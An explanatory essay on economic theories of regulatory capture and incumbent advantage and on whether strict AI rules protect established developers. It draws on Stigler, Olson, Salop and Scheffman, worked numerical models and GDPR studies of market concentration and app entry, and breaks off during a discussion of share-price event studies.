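# Do strict AI rules protect established developers? Incumbent advantage and regulatory capture

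## The charge that strict rules protect established firms

Regulation can raise a company's costs and still leave it better off, if it raises rivals' costs by more or keeps new rivals out. In economics, an incumbent is a firm already established in a market when lawmakers adopt a rule, and an entrant is one entering or considering entering that market. The suspicion that incumbents profit from strict rules, and sometimes seek them, belongs to public choice, the study of politics that assumes voters, officials and firms pursue their own interests in politics as they do in markets. Critics of laws on advanced AI now raise the same suspicion.

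If strict rules protect established firms, that would explain why companies ask for rules that will cost them money. Bruce Yandle recounts in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that London's weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta, in the thirteenth century, requiring all cloth in the realm to match the London dimensions. In 1976 Yandle joined the US Council on Wage and Price Stability to review proposed federal regulations. He hoped to save industry from needless expense, but found that industry representatives sometimes worried that his work would lead to less costly rules. Developers of the most capable AI models raised the question again in 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that the government license such models.

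### Regulation as something an industry acquires

The best-known answer comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, whose *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) concluded that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily ...". He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. Stigler treated regulation as a good with a supply and a demand. Only the state can lawfully coerce, so industries seek the use of that power, and in return they can offer political parties the votes and money they need. He rejected the views that governments regulate mainly to protect the public and that politics is too irregular to explain.

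Stigler argued that an industry has reason to prefer limits on entry or output to a cash subsidy. A subsidy attracts new firms, which share it until little is left for anyone, while a limit keeps the gain with the firms already there. His example was the US quota on oil imports, which by his figures cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have suited the industry equally well, except that refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery.

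He predicted from this that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not admitted any new trunk carriers since Congress created it in 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of federally licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, even though freight grew immensely.

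His statistical tests were less decisive. One examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take freight from the railroads. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (so that trucks competed less with trains) and where more of the roads had good surfaces. These factors accounted for about half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The results reflect both the railroads' interest and an ordinary public concern about damage to roads. A second test, on when states began to license eleven occupations, gave weak results, and Stigler acknowledged that more than half of the coefficients were statistically insignificant. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and cites the famous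 sentence as the main example.

### Few winners and many losers

Stigler still had to explain why a democracy would grant such favours when the consumers who lose far outnumber the producers who gain. Part of his answer is that voters decide rarely, and on many issues at once, so studying any one policy is seldom worth their effort. Another part draws on the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which disputed the assumption that groups with a common interest will act on it. A farmer who wants a tariff on imported grain benefits from it whether or not he pays dues to the lobby that wins it. His dues alone will also hardly ever decide whether the tariff passes, so a rational and selfish farmer will not pay them.

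How much this matters depends on the size of the group. If a measure is worth G to a group of n equal members, each member receives G/n and will pay for the whole campaign alone only if G/n exceeds the campaign's cost. Suppose a rule would add $100 million to an industry's profits and would take $10 million of lobbying to win. In an industry of two equal firms, each would gain $50 million, so either would pay the $10 million alone if necessary. In an industry of twenty equal firms, each would gain $5 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone. If the $100 million comes from ten million customers equally, each loses $10, which is hardly enough to justify the effort of learning that the rule exists.

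Large groups can still organise if they have selective incentives, Olson's term for rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. Unions have the closed shop, and professional associations have journals, referrals and insurance. In a later summary of the theory, *Collective Action* (2008), Olson observed that people who would profit from entering a cartelised industry almost never have such incentives. Some entrants are further handicapped because their companies do not exist yet when lawmakers write the rule.

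Gregory Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), applies this reasoning to AI. Because the gains from badly designed technology rules go to a few large companies while the costs spread across everyone else, he expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. This is a prediction from theory, and Stigler himself called the theory's link between an industry's concentration and its political strength a plausible conjecture. Olson's argument also applies to opponents who are few in number and have much at stake. Stigler found that states with many livestock, whose owners would have to pay the vets, licensed veterinarians later than other states did.

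### Why no industry gets everything

Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), turned the argument into a formal model and found that its strongest conclusion did not hold. In his model a politician wants the largest possible majority, M. Support falls as the regulated price p rises, because consumers object, and it grows with the industry's profit π. Profit itself depends on the price, and below the monopoly price a higher p brings a higher π. The politician does best where

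M_π = −M_p / f_p

Here M_π is the support gained from an extra dollar of profit, −M_p is the support gained from a small price cut, and f_p is the profit producers lose from that cut. At this point the politician gains as much support from leaving a dollar with the industry as from passing it to consumers through lower prices.

The price must therefore settle below the one the industry would choose. Near the monopoly price, a small cut costs producers almost nothing but still pleases consumers, so a politician who wants support will always make it. The industry could get its ideal price only if consumers did not object at all to small price increases, and consumers could get theirs only if extra profit for the industry won the politician no support.

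Peltzman drew less obvious predictions from the model, which he left for others to test. He predicted that regulation would favour producers more in depressions and consumers more in expansions. He also predicted that politicians would gain less from regulating an industry of a few firms, where the price already lies between the competitive and monopoly levels, than from regulating a very competitive industry or a monopoly.

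Politicians can also divide the gains among firms within an industry. Stigler's own oil figures show that in 1959 the smallest refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil input, while the largest received only 3.8 percent. A rule that shelters existing firms from entrants may therefore favour the smaller ones. Critics usually charge that AI rules favour the largest developers, which is a narrower claim and needs its own support.

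### Bootleggers and Baptists

In these accounts, people support a rule because they gain from it. Yandle added people who support a rule because they think it is right. His example was the American law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby vigorously for the law on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, also want it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day each week. The regulators are content because a plain ban is easy to administer.

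The pairing matters because neither group can easily replace the other. Dwight Lee suggests in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest alone might not have won the Sunday ban. Legislators need a reason they can give in public, and the Baptists provide one. Yandle thought that profiteers do best where there is a real public concern to address.

The story supports only limited conclusions. Yandle told it as a parable and named no particular state or campaign. In it, the Baptists do the lobbying, and the bootleggers could have profited without doing anything. Their profit is also not evidence for or against Sunday closing. If the ban prevents enough drunkenness and violence, it may be worth having even though it makes some bootleggers rich.

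### Effect, preference and capture

The charge that a rule favors established firms can mean that the rule entrenches them (effect), that they wanted it (preference), or that they moved it away from the public interest (capture). Each claim needs different evidence. Showing an effect requires comparing entry by new firms, prices and market shares under the rule with what they would have been without it. Evidence of preference comes from testimony, lobbying records and private letters, which sometimes conflict. Capture is the hardest to establish because it requires an account of what the public interest was.

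Stigler's article is now closely associated with the phrase "regulatory capture", although Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese point out in their essay on it that he never used the phrase there. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture more strictly, as regulation being consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Neither a benefit to the industry nor a motive is enough to prove capture. Capture does not require bribery either. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) note in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that it often works through regulators' dependence on industry expertise, or through officials who move between agencies and companies.

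An invented case shows how the claims come apart. A legislature requires a safety test for every new model of some machine.

- **Effect alone.** The established makers fight the test and lose. It prevents enough injuries to justify its cost, but small makers cannot afford it and leave the market.
- **Preference alone.** The established makers support the test because they expect it to ruin small rivals. The legislature would have passed it anyway, and an outside laboratory soon offers it so cheaply that new firms keep arriving.
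- **Capture alone.** The established makers oppose the test and lose, then press the agency until it accepts a signed form instead. The public is less safe. New firms may sign the same form, so nobody is entrenched.

In the last case the makers did want something, as the definition of capture requires, but they wanted to get rid of the rule.

Several real cases fit the charge, though imperfectly. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's later view that rules with real benefits for health or safety can still favour large firms. Proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can afford it more easily than a small innovator. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their administrative burden led many smaller banks to exit. These are claims about the rules' effects, and they could be true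 even if regulators acted entirely in good faith.

Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission the act had created "is, or can be made, of great use to the railroads". The letter proves only that one interested observer expected the commission to become useful to the railroads, though scholars have long cited it as proof of capture.

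A rule can benefit established firms without their having captured the regulator, as a radio case from 1927 suggests. The Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the broadcast spectrum, which limited the room for new stations. Every major interest group supported the decision, including listeners and manufacturers. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report "essentially zero" evidence for the common claim among historians that the quiet influence of existing broadcasters was to blame. Stigler had held that one should deduce a law's true purpose from its actual effects. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will always find some.

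Capture can also push a rule in opposite directions. What Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture, which was Stigler's main concern, makes rules stricter or costlier to keep rivals out. Corrosive capture weakens rules or their enforcement to reduce the industry's burden. Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is probably more common today, partly because so much modern regulation concerns health, safety and the environment. Companies can also agree more easily on lower costs for everybody than on barriers that help some of them and hurt others. A company's support for a rule therefore does not show which way it is pushing, because it may be backing a mild law to head off a stricter one.

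Even if capture is proven, a rule may still be worth keeping, because the public gains as long as the rule's benefits exceed its costs plus whatever capture wastes. If a rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 60, it is worth keeping and repairing when capture wastes 20, but worth replacing or abolishing when capture wastes 50. Carpenter and Moss call the first case weak capture and the second strong capture, and they suspect that strong capture is rare.

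### Frontier models, compute thresholds and risk tolerances

Frontier developers are companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. There are few such companies. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, considers this a practical advantage for the state, which can monitor a handful of firms without a large new bureaucracy. By Olson's logic, their small number also enables them to lobby together.

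Many proposed rules use a compute threshold to identify frontier models. They cover any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, which is a rough proxy for capability. Ball objects that the frontier moves quickly, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time and eventually reaches smaller firms that may be unable to comply. A threshold that burdens only the leading firms when lawmakers adopt it could therefore burden entrants later.

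A risk tolerance is the highest probability of a stated harm that a regulator will accept. A regulator might forbid the release of any model with more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a thousand deaths. Lowering the limit to a one-in-ten-million chance would make the tolerance stricter. A developer under such a rule has to make the model safe enough and also produce evidence that it is, and producing the evidence may cost more than making the model safe.

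## How a compliance cost can raise incumbents' profits

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) sets out the conditions under which a cost that every company must pay can raise the profits of some. The paper was about antitrust law, where the usual worry was predatory pricing. In predatory pricing, a large firm sells at a loss until its smaller competitors give up, and then raises its price. Salop and Scheffman argued that a firm can often do better by raising its competitors' costs.

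Predatory pricing is expensive for a large firm, because it sells the most and so loses the most, and it pays off only if the rivals leave. If the firm instead raises its rivals' costs, they cut their output at once, and it can then charge more or sell more even if they stay. Salop and Scheffman listed several ways to raise rivals' costs, including exclusive deals with distributors, advertising races and government regulation. They noted that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the firm that wants it almost nothing.

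A firm can gain when its rivals' costs rise, even if its own costs rise too. In *Raising rivals fixed costs*, Hviid and Olczak trace this idea to a 1968 article by the economist Oliver Williamson about a case against an American mining firm. An industry-wide wage agreement had raised pay at both large and small mines, but it hurt the small mines more because they relied more on labour and less on machinery than the large ones.

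### When the price rises by more than the firm's own cost

Salop and Scheffman modelled a market with one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small firms, which sell as much as they profitably can at that price. Suppose a new rule raises everyone's costs and the dominant firm keeps its output the same. It gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. For a small change, the price rises by

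Δp = ΔMC_F / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) ε_s))

Here ΔMC_F is the increase in the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities ε and ε_s measure how strongly the quantity buyers demand and the quantity the fringe supplies respond to the price. If σ is 0.5, ε is 0.5 and ε_s is 1, the price rises by half of ΔMC_F. The dominant firm then gains if its own average cost rises by less than that.

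The gain shrinks as buyers become more willing to go without the product, and disappears if they would all leave at the slightest price increase. Salop and Scheffman also found that a cost increase can raise the profits of a whole industry, small firms included, if something else keeps new firms out, marginal cost rises by more than average cost, and demand is fairly insensitive to price. Buyers usually lose, but they may gain if the measure makes the product more valuable to them, as a safety standard might.

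### Fixed and per-unit costs

Some compliance costs grow with sales, such as a fee or an inspection for each item sold. Others are fixed, such as a lawyer's time or an audit of the company's procedures. A fixed cost of $10 million a year is 1 percent of revenue for a company with $1 billion in annual sales, and half of revenue for one with $20 million. A fee of 1 percent of sales would take the same share from both.

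Unlike the costs in Salop and Scheffman's formula, a fixed cost does not depend on how much a company sells, so it gives the company no reason to change its output or price. Firms already in the market therefore cannot pass it on to customers in the short run, and it reduces their profits. They can gain from it only if it drives some competitors out or discourages others from entering.

Much of the cost of testing an AI model before release is fixed in this sense, because the tests cost about the same whether a thousand people or a hundred million will use the model. This adds to the already very large fixed cost of training. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that high training costs and low running costs push the market for the most capable models towards one or a few producers even without regulation. Finding few such producers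 after a new rule would therefore not be enough to show that the rule was the cause.

### A market with room for a fourth firm

A numerical example shows how a fixed cost can raise the profits of the firms that pay it. The market price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total quantity sold, and each unit costs 20 to make. If n identical firms each choose how much to sell, given what the others sell, each firm sells 80/(n+1) units at a margin of 80/(n+1) per unit and earns (80/(n+1))² before fixed costs.

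Three incumbents have already paid their set-up costs, and one outsider is considering entering at a cost of 250. With four firms in the market, each earns (80/5)² = 256, so the outsider would make a net profit of 6 and decides to enter. If it stayed out, each incumbent would earn (80/4)² = 400.

Now the government requires every firm to spend 100 on compliance. The outsider would earn 256 and spend 350, so it stays out. Each incumbent earns 400 − 100 = 300, which is 44 more than before the rule.

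| Compliance cost | Firms in the market | Price | Profit of each incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 36 | 256 |
| 3 for every firm | 4 | 36 | 253 |
| 100 for every firm | 3 | 40 | 300 |
| 150 for every firm | 3 | 40 | 250 |
| 100 for incumbents, entrant exempt | 4 | 36 | 156 |

The incumbents gain only if the compliance cost is between 6 and 144. If it is below 6, the outsider still enters and the incumbents pay for compliance for no benefit. If it is above 144, the rule keeps the outsider out but costs each incumbent more than the 144 it gains from having one fewer competitor. Established firms that want protection from entry should therefore favor a moderately expensive rule and oppose a very expensive one.

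An exemption for the entrant reverses the result. The fourth firm enters as before, and each incumbent earns 256 − 100 = 156. A law that exempts developers below a certain revenue, as some AI laws do, brings the market closer to this case.

The example works because the outsider was close to breaking even. If entry cost 100 instead of 250, the outsider would earn 156 without the rule. Only a compliance cost above 156 would keep it out, and a cost that high would also leave the incumbents worse off. If entry cost 300, the outsider would have stayed out anyway, and the rule would just reduce each incumbent's profit from 400 to 300. So someone who claims that a rule protects incumbents has to show both that compliance is expensive and that the extra cost would turn away firms that would otherwise have entered.

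In the example, the higher price costs consumers 248 in total, while the three incumbents together gain 132 and the outsider loses the 6 it would have earned. The net loss is 122, so the rule is worth having only if it prevents more harm than that.

### The GDPR's costs for small firms

The best-studied test of this mechanism is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits how companies collect, use and share personal data, and applies to companies anywhere in the world that serve people in the EU. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Much of the compliance cost is fixed, because companies have to review how they handle data and many have to appoint a data protection officer.

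Several studies have found that the burden fell mainly on small firms. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), a working paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente, compared companies with more and less exposure to European markets, before and after the law took effect. Profits fell by 8 percent at exposed companies and by almost twice as much at small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2024 version of the study in which technology firms' profits fell by only 2.1 percent.

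Other cost estimates also look smaller on inspection. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025), reporting on a review of dozens of papers, cites one analysis in which compliance raised costs by more than 20 percent, but that figure appears to refer only to the cost of data. Data makes up a small share of most companies' spending, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites an estimate that total production costs rose by 0.1 to 0.6 percent. An increase of that size would deter only entrants for whom entry was already barely worthwhile, like the outsider in the example.

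Economists disagree about whether to exempt small firms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* favours reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies, as India's data protection law allows the government to do. The Nobel laureate Jean Tirole has argued that restrictions on storing and using data tend to favour large companies, but he would rather standardise compliance and help small firms with it than exempt them. The French data protection authority, CNIL, reports his view in its conference summary, *Event "GDPR: What Economic Impact?"* (2025).

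### Web technology vendors

The most direct evidence on market structure concerns the companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and social media buttons. When someone opens a web page, the browser contacts these vendors' servers, so an outsider can see which ones the site uses. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) scanned more than 27,000 popular websites just before the GDPR took effect and thirteen more times by early December 2018. They used a connection that made them appear to be visiting from France.

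One week after the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4, or about 15 percent. Three quarters of the fall came within days of the deadline, which makes it hard to attribute to anything but the law. The cuts fell more heavily on small vendors. Johnson and colleagues measured the resulting concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares and ranges from near zero to 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose 17 percent for all vendors, from 146 to 171, and 25 percent for advertising vendors, from 348 to 436.

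Google and Facebook account for the increase. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. Without the two companies' vendors, the index would have fallen by about 6 percent. But both companies lost customers. The share of sites using Google Analytics fell from 78.3 to 72.0 percent, and the share using Facebook fell from 49.8 to 45.0 percent. The two companies had a larger share of a smaller market, and the study has no data on prices or profits to show whether they were better off.

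The mechanism also differs somewhat from the one in the four-firm example. Small vendors lost market share because websites, their customers, preferred to share data with fewer and larger partners. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a large vendor may offer a better product, or better compliance that lowers the website's own legal risk. Concentration rose by the same 25 points at sites with and without a consent-management tool, although many people had expected consent notices to favour well-known names. A rule that makes customers liable for their suppliers' conduct can thus help large suppliers even if small ones can afford to comply.

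By the end of 2018, the number of vendors per site and the overall index had returned to their starting levels. Advertising was the only one of the four largest vendor categories that was still more concentrated, by 6.3 percent, though several small categories were too. The effect may have been temporary. But regulators imposed no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have resumed their old practices once they saw that nobody was enforcing the law. The number of vendors had also been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group of sites unaffected by the law, so they trusted their one-week figures more than the later ones.

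### Later measurements and a contrary result

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, a larger and longer study by Christian Peukert and colleagues, also found rising concentration. It followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Sites outside the law's reach also cut back on vendors, which helps explain why a clean comparison group is so hard to find.

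Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, attempted one anyway. They compared 294 publishers inside and outside the EU from May 2017 to December 2019. Trackers, which are software that vendors place on websites, increased by about 6 per site in the EU and 10 elsewhere. They conclude that the law left the average EU publisher with about 23 trackers instead of 27, a reduction of 15 percent. If so, the recovery that Johnson and colleagues saw may have been ordinary growth that concealed a lasting effect. The estimate is imprecise, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about one tracker to seven. It also assumes that both groups would otherwise have added equally many trackers, although the EU sites began with almost twice as many.

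*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) found that small websites' traffic was especially vulnerable to the law, which is consistent with pressure towards concentration. However, the effect did not rise or fall steadily with site size.

In social media, by contrast, Yang and Liu (2025) found in *Data rule hanging over platform competition* that the GDPR significantly reduced concentration in the EU market up to 2020, with a stronger effect on large companies, and had very little effect afterwards. Johnson and colleagues' data contain weak evidence of the same effect. Concentration among social media vendors rose by 3.8 percent in the first week but was 3.6 percent below its starting level by December. A platform that depends on personal data has more to lose from a privacy law than a small competitor with little data, and that loss can outweigh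 the platform's greater ability to pay lawyers.

According to CNIL's summary of the conference, Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy economist at Carnegie Mellon University, said that the effect on market concentration appears to be short-term. CNIL enforces the GDPR and has an interest in that conclusion, but the vendor data are consistent with it for the market as a whole and for three of the four largest categories, though not for advertising.

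### Apps that left and apps that never arrived

Vendor data cover companies that were already in the market. The main evidence on entry is *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which uses quarterly data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but about 600,000 left in the quarter when GDPR took effect. The number of available apps fell by roughly a third within a year. The number of new apps per quarter was 47 percent lower after the law took effect.

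The apps that left accounted for only about 3 percent of usage, and losing them mattered less than losing the apps that were never released. Developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the higher cost deterred successful apps as well as failures. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimate from a model of demand that a permanent fall in entry of this size would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32 percent and total usage by 31 percent.

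Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had caused much of the exit. Google announced new technical requirements in December 2017, and in 2018 it removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day in late March, two months before the law applied. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost about a tenth of its apps over the period in question, not a third.

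This objection seriously weakens the exit result. Janßen and colleagues point out that the apps that left had received fewer updates and had more often asked for sensitive data. Google's clean-up explains both facts at least as well as the GDPR does, since Google was removing old apps and apps that took sensitive data without a privacy policy. Comparing exit rates by country doesn't settle the matter either. Within a year, 42 percent of apps from EU developers left, compared with 38 to 50 percent in six countries outside the EU, so either the law affected developers everywhere or something else affected them all.

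The fall in entry is better supported, because new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store by late 2018, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. However, a general slowdown in the app business would also have affected both stores, and the study has no unaffected market to help rule this out.

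It is harder to tell whether established developers profited. Janßen and colleagues estimate 47 percent fewer apps and 31 percent less usage, which would leave the average remaining app with almost a third more use than before. The four-firm example predicts this kind of gain. But most apps are free and earn money from advertising, and 38 percent of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. If each user brought in less money, the extra use may not have raised profits.

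### Why these results do not reveal intent

Garrett Johnson, who led the vendor study, later reviewed the wider research on the GDPR. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* quotes him as saying that this research has "largely—though not universally—documented harms to firms", along with some improvements in privacy. This is fairly good evidence that strict rules can have the effect of protecting incumbents. Entry fell, small firms bore more of the cost, and the largest advertising technology vendors gained market share for at least half a year.

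The studies measure the choices of websites, app developers and users, so they are not evidence of what those vendors wanted. Google's share of the vendor market would have risen in the same way whether Google had lobbied for the law, fought it or ignored it. Lobbying records or internal documents might show which it did, but the studies did not use them.

Large companies have not always welcomed the GDPR. In 2025 Amazon sponsored a study by the economists Francesco Decarolis and Cristiana Firullo, which found that the law had cut small firms' profits and reduced venture investment, as MLex's *GDPR needs 'risk-based' changes to combat heavy economic burden, study finds* (2025) reports. Funding this study would be surprising if Amazon valued the law as a barrier to small competitors. But a company's position in 2025 is weak evidence of what it wanted a decade earlier, and a company can gain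 from a law in one line of business and lose in another.

Showing regulatory capture would also require evidence that the industry had bent the law away from the public interest. The GDPR was meant to protect privacy, and it had some success. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50 percent before the law to about 44 percent afterwards, although part of that decline had begun earlier. Regulators also penalized the two companies that gained the most market share. CNIL fined Google €100 million in December 2020 and €150 million in January 2022, when it also fined Facebook €60 million.

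## How limits on output or entry create rents for existing firms

A firm can also profit from a rule that limits how much its industry may produce. The limit makes the product scarce, buyers bid up the price, and the firms that may still sell it keep the increase. Economists use the term scarcity rent for profit that exists only because a rule restricts how much firms may produce or which firms may produce. The refiners in Stigler's oil example earned such rents from their import quotas.

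James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, two founders of public choice, applied the idea to pollution in "Polluters' Profits and Political Response" (1975). Most economists recommended taxing pollution, but governments usually set limits for individual polluters. Buchanan and Tullock argued that the polluters preferred limits and had the means to get them. According to Hahn's summary in *The political economy of environmental regulation* (1990), limits raise existing firms' profits by keeping new firms out, while a tax raises every firm's costs without keeping anyone out.

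### A quota and a tax that cut output equally

Suppose ten identical firms make a product whose price is P = 120 − Q, where Q is the total quantity sold. Each firm makes 10 units at its lowest possible average cost of 20, which includes an ordinary return for the owners. Together the firms sell 100 units at a price of 20, so they make no profit beyond that return. Pollution is proportional to output, and the government wants to cut both by a fifth.

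It could limit each firm to 8 units and admit no new firms. The plants would then run below their most efficient scale, and average cost would rise to 22. But only 80 units would reach the market, so the price would rise to 40 and each firm would make a profit of 8 × (40 − 22) = 144. The firms would do better than with no rule, because the price would rise by 20 and average cost by only 2.

The ten firms could try to agree on the same cut without the government, but each would have a reason to cheat. If one firm went back to 10 units while the others kept to 8, the price would fall only to 38. That firm would earn 10 × (38 − 20) = 180, and the others' profits would fall to 144 each. If all ten cheated, profits would return to zero. A quota solves this problem because the government punishes any firm that exceeds it. *The Political Economy of Environmental Policy* (Oates and Portney, 2001)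 compares the outcome to that of a cartel.

Suppose the government instead taxes the product at 20 a unit. A firm's cost including the tax is then at least 40 a unit, and at first all ten firms lose money. Two eventually close. The other eight make 10 units each, and the price of 40 just covers their costs and the tax. Output and price are the same as under the quota, but the state collects 20 × 80 = 1,600 and the firms make no profit.

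Buyers lose 1,800 under either the quota or the tax. Under the quota, firms gain 1,440, so society loses 360, not counting the benefit of less pollution. Under the tax, the state gains 1,600, so society loses only 200. The quota costs 160 more because ten plants produce 8 units each when eight plants could produce 10 each.

### What happens if new firms can enter

Oates and Portney point out that Buchanan and Tullock's argument holds only where the limits effectively restrict entry. Suppose the government limits every firm to 8 units but lets anyone start a new firm on the same terms. The profit of 144 per firm attracts newcomers. An eleventh firm lowers the price to 32, and a twelfth lowers it to 24. A thirteenth would lower it to 16, below the average cost of 22, so entry stops at twelve. Each firm then makes a profit of 16.

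The limit has also largely failed to reduce pollution. Twelve firms make 96 units, so output has fallen by 4 percent instead of 20. Spulber (1985) found the same problem in a more general model. If the government sets the ideal limit for each firm but leaves entry free, too many firms enter, each produces too little to be efficient, and total pollution is too high. A government that wants to cut pollution therefore needs to cap the total or the number of firms, whether or not the existing firms have asked for protection.

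Existing firms do even worse if the limit does not apply to newcomers. Two new firms making 10 units each would bring the price back to 20, and each of the original ten would lose 2 on every unit. Governments can instead favor existing firms by exempting their plants from standards that new plants must meet.

### Who receives the rent

A government can cap output without giving the rent to existing firms. Suppose it issues 80 tradable permits, each for one unit of output. Each permit is worth 20, because the product sells for 40 and costs 20 to make at the best scale. If the government auctions the permits, it collects 1,600, as it would from the tax. If it instead gives each original firm eight permits for free, each firm receives a gift worth 160.

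| Rule | Firms producing | Total output | Price | Gain of each original firm | State revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Quota of 8 each, entry barred | 10 | 80 | 40 | 144 | 0 |
| Quota of 8 each, entry open | 12 | 96 | 24 | 16 | 0 |
| Tax of 20 a unit, after two firms close | 8 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 1,600 |
| 80 tradable permits, auctioned | 8 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 1,600 |
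| 80 tradable permits, free to original firms | 8 | 80 | 40 | 160 | 0 |

Free permits are worth more to the firms than fixed quotas because two firms can sell theirs and close, leaving the rest to produce at the lowest cost. Oates and Portney credit Donald Dewees with showing in 1983 that an industry could well prefer free tradable permits to fixed limits. Fullerton's *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies* (2001) makes the general point that eight kinds of policy, including taxes, permits and legal liability, can be designed to be equally efficient and still distribute the gains and losses differently.

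The firms' preference for a quota over a tax also depends on what happens to the tax revenue. In another part of their article, where the polluters are two consumers choosing a rule for themselves, Buchanan and Tullock wrongly thought that one of them might prefer equal quotas to a tax. Main and Baird (1976), in a comment also titled *Polluters’ Profits and Political Response*, showed that both would prefer the tax if they got the revenue back in equal shares and valued it in full. This correction does not affect the firms' case, because firms normally do not get their taxes back. But if the state returned the 1,600 in tax revenue to the ten original firms in equal shares, each would receive 160 and prefer the tax to the quota.

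Industry's dislike of pollution taxes is weak evidence that it wants to keep rivals out, because a firm with no hope of doing so would still have good reason to prefer a standard. A taxed firm pays to control its pollution and then pays tax on whatever remains. Oates and Portney cite research suggesting that these tax payments can be far larger than the money wasted by inefficient standards.

Governments may have had their own reasons for choosing standards. Many environmentalists objected that taxes and tradable permits put the environment up for sale. Oates and Portney also cite a 1981 study by Steven Kelman, who found that hardly anyone in American policymaking in the late 1970s could explain the case for such instruments. A quota may also sometimes be the better policy. Yohe noted in his comment, *Polluters’ Profits and Political Response*, that economists who studied regulation under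 uncertainty had come to doubt that their profession's general preference for taxes was fully justified.

Oates and Portney think Stigler's theory does not explain environmental law very well. Pollution harms people across society, and controlling it often costs polluters a great deal, so they think it "misleading at best" to describe polluting industries as the instigators of these laws. They also observe that environmental groups have organised far more successfully than Olson's theory predicts. But they accept that some companies have shaped particular rules to their own advantage.

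### Share prices and the cotton dust standard

If a rule is going to create rents, the shares of the companies that will receive them should rise when investors learn of it. Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, looked for such gains in two American cases: a limit on cotton dust in textile mills, and an air pollution ruling that affected copper smelters. They used event studies, which compare the actual return on a company's shares with the return that movements in the whole market would lead one to expect. In a common version, the researcher estimates

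R_t = α + βM_t + γD_t + e_t

Here R_t is the return on the shares in period t, M_t is the return on the market, and e_t is the part of the shares' return that the equation leaves unexplained. D_t equals 1 during the event and 0 otherwise, so γ measures the abnormal return. If a share that usually moves one for one with the market rises 5 percent in a month when the market rises 2 percent, its abnormal return is 3 percent.

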